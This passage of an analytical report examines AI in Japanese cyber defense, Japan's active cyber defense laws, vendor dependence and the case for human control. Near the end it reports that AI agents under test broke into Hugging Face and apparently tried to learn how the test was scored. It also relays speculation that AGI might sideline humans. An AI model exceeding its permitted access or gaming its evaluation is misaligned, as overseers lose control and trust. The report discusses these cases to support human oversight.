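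For smaller companies in Japan, the lack of security staff is a more basic problem than burnout. An IPA survey for fiscal 2024, which the trainees cite, found that only 9.3% of small and medium-sized companies had dedicated security staff, and 63.6% provided no security training. A company without an analyst has no triage to automate and nobody qualified to check the AI's alarms. It might benefit more from paying an outside firm to monitor its systems. That firm could use AI, so Matsubara's argument may apply better to companies like NTT than to many of their customers.

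Neither Matsubara's sources nor the IPA trial measured analysts' hours before and after a team adopted AI, so they don't show whether automation has reduced anyone's workload. Even a good tool might not shorten the working day. If a team has been ignoring 42% of its alerts and AI starts handling a third of the routine ones, a sensible manager will have the analysts look at some of the ignored alerts, which makes the company safer but keeps the analysts just as busy. Matsubara wants both faster defense and less burnout, but burnout will fall only if managers leave some of the saved time unused.

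Introducing the tools also takes time. The trainees spent 0.6 person-months on the email trial, two on threat intelligence and one on strategy, not counting time spent setting up the local models. They concluded that such projects need people who understand both AI and security, who are in short supply on an understaffed team.

### One platform and one supplier

Matsubara's advice to seek a centralized platform makes sense for triage. An analyst who can see an email, the website it links to and the login that followed on one screen will decide faster than one who has to search three systems. Her warning about depending on one vendor, for which she cites the CrowdStrike outage, concerns a separate issue, which is how much power security software has over the computers it protects.

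CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows so that it can stop attacks. Microsoft estimated that the faulty update of July 2024 crashed 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but many machines could no longer start properly, and staff had to repair them one by one. There was no attacker, although David Beabout of NTT Security Holdings mentioned the incident in the same set of forecasts as an example of attackers exploiting weak links.

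A platform that only collects and analyzes information would do less damage if it failed, because the computers would keep working while analysts temporarily lost their view of the network. The danger is greater if the platform can also block accounts or shut down machines, as the "response" part of the AI-powered detection and response that Matsubara recommends may require. A reasonable compromise is to collect the information in one place, but introduce updates gradually and keep a way of working without the platform. Having a second supplier for everything would be safer still, but it would bring back the extra screens and duplicate alerts that a central platform is meant to reduce.

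AI makes defenders depend on whoever supplies the model. In June 2026 the Japanese group SoftBank began selling a service that finds and fixes vulnerabilities with OpenAI's technology, according to クラウド Watch's *ソフトバンク、OpenAIのAIを活用したセキュリティソリューション「PaaS」を提供 脆弱性の検出から修正までを自動化* (2026). The supplier can also decide who gets its best tools. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, found 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, but OpenAI offers it only to defenders who pass a strict review, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、サイバーセキュリティ特化型「GPT-6 Cyber」発表 Firefoxの未知の脆弱性81件を発見* (2026). Keeping such a model away from criminals is reasonable, but defenders who fail the review cannot use it either.

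In July 2026, two NTT companies announced a cyber-risk service based on frontier AI (the most capable models available), according to クラウド Watch's *NTTデータとNTTドコモビジネス、フロンティアAIを活用したサイバーリスク対応サービスを提供* (2026). NTT's vulnerability-finding technology, announced on November 16, instead combines several open-weight models that run on an organization's own computers. NTT avoided outside services for this technology because they require companies to send out confidential code, can become expensive, and create dependence on a particular service, according to 日本時事新聞's *NTT、ソースコードを外に出さず脆弱性を探すAI技術 解析の成功率48％を63％に* (2026).

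NTT's researchers wrote a guide to where flaws tend to occur in programs and built it into the steps the AI follows. They tested the method on CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, with 1,507 tasks based on real flaws that developers have since fixed. In each task, the AI receives a description of the flaw and the old source code, and must write an input that makes the old version of the program fail but not the repaired one. On 150 tasks about memory corruption, a kind of flaw that can let an attacker take over a program, the success rate rose from 48% to 63%.

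This is a solid improvement, but the task is narrower than finding vulnerabilities from scratch because the AI is told what the flaw is. NTT's announcement doesn't name the models or the hardware, and it gives no frontier model's score on the same 150 tasks to support its headline's description of the technology as approaching frontier AI. NTT plans to add the technology gradually to its existing services, according to News On Japan's *NTT Develops Proprietary AI to Detect Software Vulnerabilities*, but has given no launch date.

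This kind of work should send fewer false alarms to people than phishing detection does, because a program can often check the AI's answer by running the input and seeing whether the software fails. Confirmed flaws still need repairs, and NTT acknowledges that organizations already face large numbers of newly published vulnerabilities. It is researching how to determine which ones affect a given organization and which to deal with first. Until such methods exist, better tools for finding flaws may well add to the workload of overworked teams.

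The IPA trial gives some idea of what a company would have to spend and give up to avoid relying on outside services. The best local model matched the cloud model on invented emails and came close on threat intelligence, but it took two and a half times as long per report and wrote weaker strategies. Processing a million emails in 12 hours would take about 50 machines and cost roughly 40 million yen. Most small companies could not afford that, though a large one with secrets to protect could. The trainees' cheaper suggestion is to build systems in which the model is easy to replace. This would help a company whose AI supplier raises its prices or withdraws a model, though it would not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage.

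## Policy advice for Japan and its allies, and the case for human control

Matsubara's policy advice is mostly about surviving attacks, and little of it depends on AI. She draws the advice from Ukraine's experience and from two ransomware attacks in Japan, the first of which happened nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Ukraine, Kojima and Nagoya

Matsubara told SecurityWeek that Ukraine made good use of the eight years between Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion in 2022, while repeated cyberattacks disrupted Ukraine's critical infrastructure. In December 2015, for example, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers, and staff restored it within hours by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand. Matsubara thinks the Ukrainians did well what other countries had "known for years", and that they started before the war, when it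 was easier to find the money and people.

This is plausible, but one country's experience can't show how much of its resilience came from preparation. Ukraine also received a lot of help from foreign governments and technology companies. And preparation didn't stop every attack. In December 2023 attackers knocked out Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million customers.

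The Japanese cases, which Matsubara described to Food Digital as "wake-up calls", are smaller. In February 2022 ransomware hit Kojima Press Industry, a Toyota parts supplier. The attackers got in through a remote-access device at a Kojima subsidiary, and Toyota stopped all 14 of its Japanese plants for a day. In July 2023 the LockBit ransomware disabled the system that runs the container terminals at the Port of Nagoya, and cargo handling stopped for about two days. Recovery took longer because the operators also found a virus in their backup data. Nobody has shown that AI played a part in either attack.

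### Which advice concerns AI

| Advice | What it involves | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Layered defense | Several barriers, so that one failure doesn't expose everything | General; more urgent if attacks become more frequent |
| Constant testing ("red teaming") | Authorized testers attack the organization's own systems | General; more urgent if attackers find new weaknesses faster |
| Backups | Copies of data that an intruder can't reach | General |
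| Least privilege | Each user and program gets only the access it needs | General, but it also limits what an AI agent can do |
| Network segmentation | Barriers between parts of a network | General; more urgent if intruders move at machine speed |
| Executive support | Security chiefs have allies on the board and enough resources | General |
| Shared threat intelligence and work with allies | Companies and governments warn each other | Partly direct, since Matsubara wants AI to help analyze the information |
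| Automation of defenders' tasks | Software takes over part of the routine work | Direct |
| Humans in the loop | People set the principles that AI must follow | Direct |

The advice on backups is harder to follow than it sounds. Matsubara told Food Digital that Japan had the lowest rate of ransomware infection among 15 major countries and that its victims were less likely to pay. She cited Yukimi Sohta of the security company Proofpoint, who credits the habit of preparing for natural disasters, a culture that discourages paying criminals, and insurance that doesn't cover ransoms. But backups that would survive an earthquake may still be lost if an intruder can reach them over the network. In a Japanese police survey of ransomware victims in 2023, about 83% of those who tried to restore their data from backups failed to recover it fully.

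Executive support matters because executives have to fund such measures and decide when to shut a system down. Matsubara praised Kojima's president for explaining, in a video released by Toyota's own media outlet, how the two companies had handled the attack. Other companies could learn from the account without being attacked themselves.

Matsubara also wants closer cooperation between Japan and its allies, including in Europe. For example, after the Nagoya attack, Japanese police developed a tool to recover files locked by LockBit, and Europol, the European Union's police agency, helped make it available to victims in other countries in February 2024. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* discusses a joint statement of February 2025 in which Japan and the United States proposed using AI to deepen their exchange of information about cyber threats.

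### What Japan's laws allow

On May 16, 2025, parliament passed the two acts that make up Japan's system of active cyber defense. The table follows the National Cybersecurity Office's summary, *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), and the dates in Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026).

| Measure | Main limits | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure companies must register important equipment and report incidents | Covers only companies that the government has designated | October 1, 2026 |
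| Police and the Self-Defense Forces may enter and disable servers used in attacks | Urgent risk of serious harm; prior approval from an independent commission, unless there is no time | October 1, 2026 |
| The government may collect and analyze communications data | The commission's approval or an agreement with the user; no communications purely within Japan | By November 23, 2027 |

To disable a server, officers log in remotely, perhaps through the same weakness that the attackers used. They check which programs are running, then delete the harmful ones or change the settings to lock the attackers out. If the server is abroad, they must first consult the foreign minister. The Self-Defense Forces also need an order from the prime minister to defend civilian infrastructure. The prime minister can give this order only if the attack is highly organized and comes from abroad, and if there is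 a special need for military skills or information.

When the government collects communications data, software must pick out technical details related to attacks, such as internet addresses and commands, and immediately delete everything else. No person may look at the data before this step. The text and subject lines of emails are off limits.

In late 2026, therefore, Japan can disable an attacker's server but doesn't yet have the traffic data that should help find it. Until it gets that data, it depends on incident reports and on what companies and allies tell it. The reports will miss a lot, because only designated companies have to file them. As of July 2025 the government had designated 257 companies in 15 sectors, which include ports but not manufacturing, so another attack like the one on Kojima would probably not have to be reported. Recorded Future expects attackers to pay more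 attention to suppliers like Kojima and to the foreign subsidiaries of Japanese companies.

Matsubara's description of the security-clearance law is partly wrong. She told Food Digital that Japan enacted the Economic Security Promotion Act in 2022 and that "the revised act in May 2025" lets the government issue clearances to employees in critical infrastructure. Cyber Magazine repeated this in July 2026. The clearance rules are in a separate law, the Act on the Protection and Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information. Parliament passed it in May 2024, together with an amendment that added ports to the Economic Security Promotion Act. The clearance law took effect in May 2025.

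Matsubara is right about the main effect, that the government can share classified information about threats to infrastructure with companies outside the defense industry. But for an employee of an electricity company to get a clearance, the company must meet security standards and sign a contract with the government, and the employee must consent to a background check covering matters such as debts, drinking and criminal convictions. She also presented this sharing as an alternative to companies reporting incidents to the government, but the active cyber defense law makes such reports compulsory.

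Clearances may also help with the cooperation she wants, since allies have more reason to share secrets with a country that protects them. In *Japan's Information Security*, Hughes and Ogi (2026) connect Japan's recent changes in this area with the demands of working with the United States and other partners.

### Privacy, foreign servers and speed

Japan's constitution guarantees the secrecy of communications. The lawyer Yuichi Kaido (2025), in *能動的サイバー防御法案を考える*, called the legislation a bill for constantly monitoring the internet and striking first in cyberspace. Kaido doubted that the commission could protect privacy. He also argued that the police should not be trusted with such powers, citing the Tokyo police's wrongful arrest of executives at the machinery maker Ohkawara Kakohki.

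The government replies that software discards the content of messages and that the commission checks what officials do with the rest. According to KDDI Research (2026), *我が国における能動的サイバー防御法制の動向*, the expert panel behind the law explained that an ordinary warrant wouldn't work because officials need the data before an attack has happened, so they can't specify in advance which communications matter. This difficulty is real, but critics worry because the government therefore has to collect the traffic of many innocent people to find a few attackers. Matsubara's employer, NTT, isn't neutral, since one of its executives sat on the panel and telecommunications companies will have to help supply the data.

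AI makes the privacy objection stronger. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* warns that AI pattern recognition is blurring the line between technical data and information that identifies a person. A list of times and internet addresses might reveal that someone contacts a particular clinic every week, without anyone reading a message. Opposition parties also feared that police would use the data in criminal investigations. The parties that supported the law added a resolution demanding that the government use it only for cyber defense, according to Communications of the ACM's *Securing Japan from Online Attacks*, but such resolutions aren't legally binding.

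The exclusion of domestic communications may not last. After the autumn's wave of data breaches, the government and ruling parties began discussing whether to monitor them as well, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulling Expanding Cyberdefense Monitoring to Domestic Comms* (2026). Ziegler's *Japans Regierung will das Kommunikationsgeheimnis im Kampf gegen Cyberangriffe aufweichen* (2026) reports that they were still considering it in early December. Ruling-party members argue that the present law doesn't provide enough information to prevent attacks. A technical argument for the change is that attackers often work through chains of hijacked devices, some of them in Japan. But the power to collect cross-border data hasn't taken effect yet, so nobody knows from experience whether it is sufficient. In an October 2024 decision that Kaido cites, Germany's constitutional court found fault with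 a similar German power, partly because the rules for filtering out purely domestic communications were inadequate.

A member of the government compared the new power to enter servers abroad to the ability to strike enemy bases, according to TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始* (2026). But the server might belong to a hospital in a friendly country, and the hospital might not know it has been hacked. The National Cybersecurity Office relies partly on the doctrine of necessity in international law. The doctrine can excuse entering the server if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and doesn't seriously harm the other country's essential interests. It will be harder to show that the danger was imminent when an operation is more preventive.

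Other critics think the law is too cautious. RealClearWire's *Japan and Cyberspace Exist in an Existential Clash* (2025) argues that there is no time for judicial review once an attack is under way. The law lets officers who can't wait for approval act first and notify the commission promptly afterwards. If AI makes attacks faster, officers may need this exception so often that it becomes the normal procedure. The commission must report to parliament the numbers of approvals and after-the-fact notifications, which would at least make such a change visible.

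### The theory about China

Matsubara told SecurityWeek that, in public sources, she had never seen China aim destructive cyber operations at "our critical infrastructure". A common explanation is that China fears American retaliation. Matsubara instead suspects that China saw defenders learn from Russia's attacks how to counter them, and is saving its own methods for a surprise, though she says she has no proof.

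In February 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had entered the networks of critical infrastructure so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. The group had kept access to some of them for at least five years. It mostly used administrative tools already on the victims' computers, which left defenders little malicious software to study. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office also lists Volt Typhoon as an example of intrusion in preparation for an emergency.

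This fits Matsubara's theory, but it fits the usual explanation equally well, since a country that fears retaliation would also prepare quietly and wait. Much of China's known activity in Japan can be explained even more simply as espionage, because spies want to stay unnoticed. The Jackson School of International Studies' *Cybersecurity Profile 2025 Japan* (2025) describes espionage since 2019 by MirrorFace, a group believed to belong to the Chinese military. Recorded Future considers intelligence collection China's main aim in Japan.

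An April 2025 news story counts somewhat against the theory. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the Volt Typhoon intrusions at a meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans present took this as a warning over Taiwan. Hinting at its plans helps a government that wants to deter an opponent, but gives away the advantage if it relies on surprise. In either case, defenders should look for intruders already inside their networks and not treat a lack of disruption as evidence of safety.

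### AGI and humans in the loop

In the same interview, Matsubara compared early generative AI to a baby that makes mistakes and depends on its parents to feed it training data and algorithms. The interviewer, Kevin Townsend, extended the comparison to a rebellious teenager and suggested that this phase would arrive with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Townsend also said that humans would need to be in the loop to survive "teenage AGI".

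But the fears about AGI are largely Matsubara's own. She said it might "consider" humans an obstacle to progress and remove them from decisions, and that it could endanger lives to improve efficiency and control costs. She also thought it might install itself as a political or religious leader and ignore human emotions and culture. She concluded that "as long as humans exist, humans will have to stay in the loop" to define the principles technologies must follow.

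An analogy can make an idea easier to grasp and suggest what to look for, but it supports a prediction only if similar causes produce the behavior in both cases. Teenagers rebel partly because of hormones, friends and a wish to run their own lives, and nobody has shown that AI systems have equivalents. AI becomes less dependent on people largely because developers make it more capable and companies give it more access. The comparison also works against Matsubara's conclusion, since good parents eventually stop supervising their children.

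Her remark about efficiency contains a better argument, which is that a system pursuing a goal may bypass human approval simply because approval is in the way. This requires neither rebellion nor AGI. Something like this happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored ("Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", August 2026). The incident is evidence that agents can exceed their limits while pursuing an ordinary goal, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a future system would seek political power.

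Keeping a human "in the loop" is often incompatible with automation at attackers' speed if it means that a person has to approve every action. Motohiro Tsuchiya, a Keio University professor who served on the government's expert panel, says that some incidents may now require a response in less than an hour, according to News On Japan's *AI Transforms Cyber Conflict as Deterrence Becomes More Difficult*. A person can make one important decision in an hour, but not hundreds of small ones. Tsuchiya still considers human judgment essential because unexpected situations will keep arising.

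Human control, as Matsubara words it, does not require a person to approve every action. People can define principles in advance and let software act within them. A company might let its software disconnect a single laptop without approval, because staff can reconnect it in minutes if the alarm was false, but require a person's decision before it shuts down a factory or a hospital's network. The software should also be unable to change its own permissions. Rules alone wouldn't have been enough in the OpenAI case, where the agents went beyond what their developers intended, so someone also has to be able to notice when the system does this and stop it.

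That person needs skills that automation can erode. At a government meeting in September 2025, recorded in 総務省's *サイバーセキュリティタスクフォース（第47回）議事要旨* (2025), a member whose company was automating its incident response said that round-the-clock AI was useful but made it harder to pass skills on to new staff. The member wanted people to remain able to recover systems by hand if the AI stopped. Yu Arai of NTT DATA Group replied that such skills would become more valuable as they became rarer, but warned against a pause in hiring that would leave nobody to take over if AI failed. The Ukrainian engineers were able to restore power in 2015 because they still knew how to run the substations without computers.
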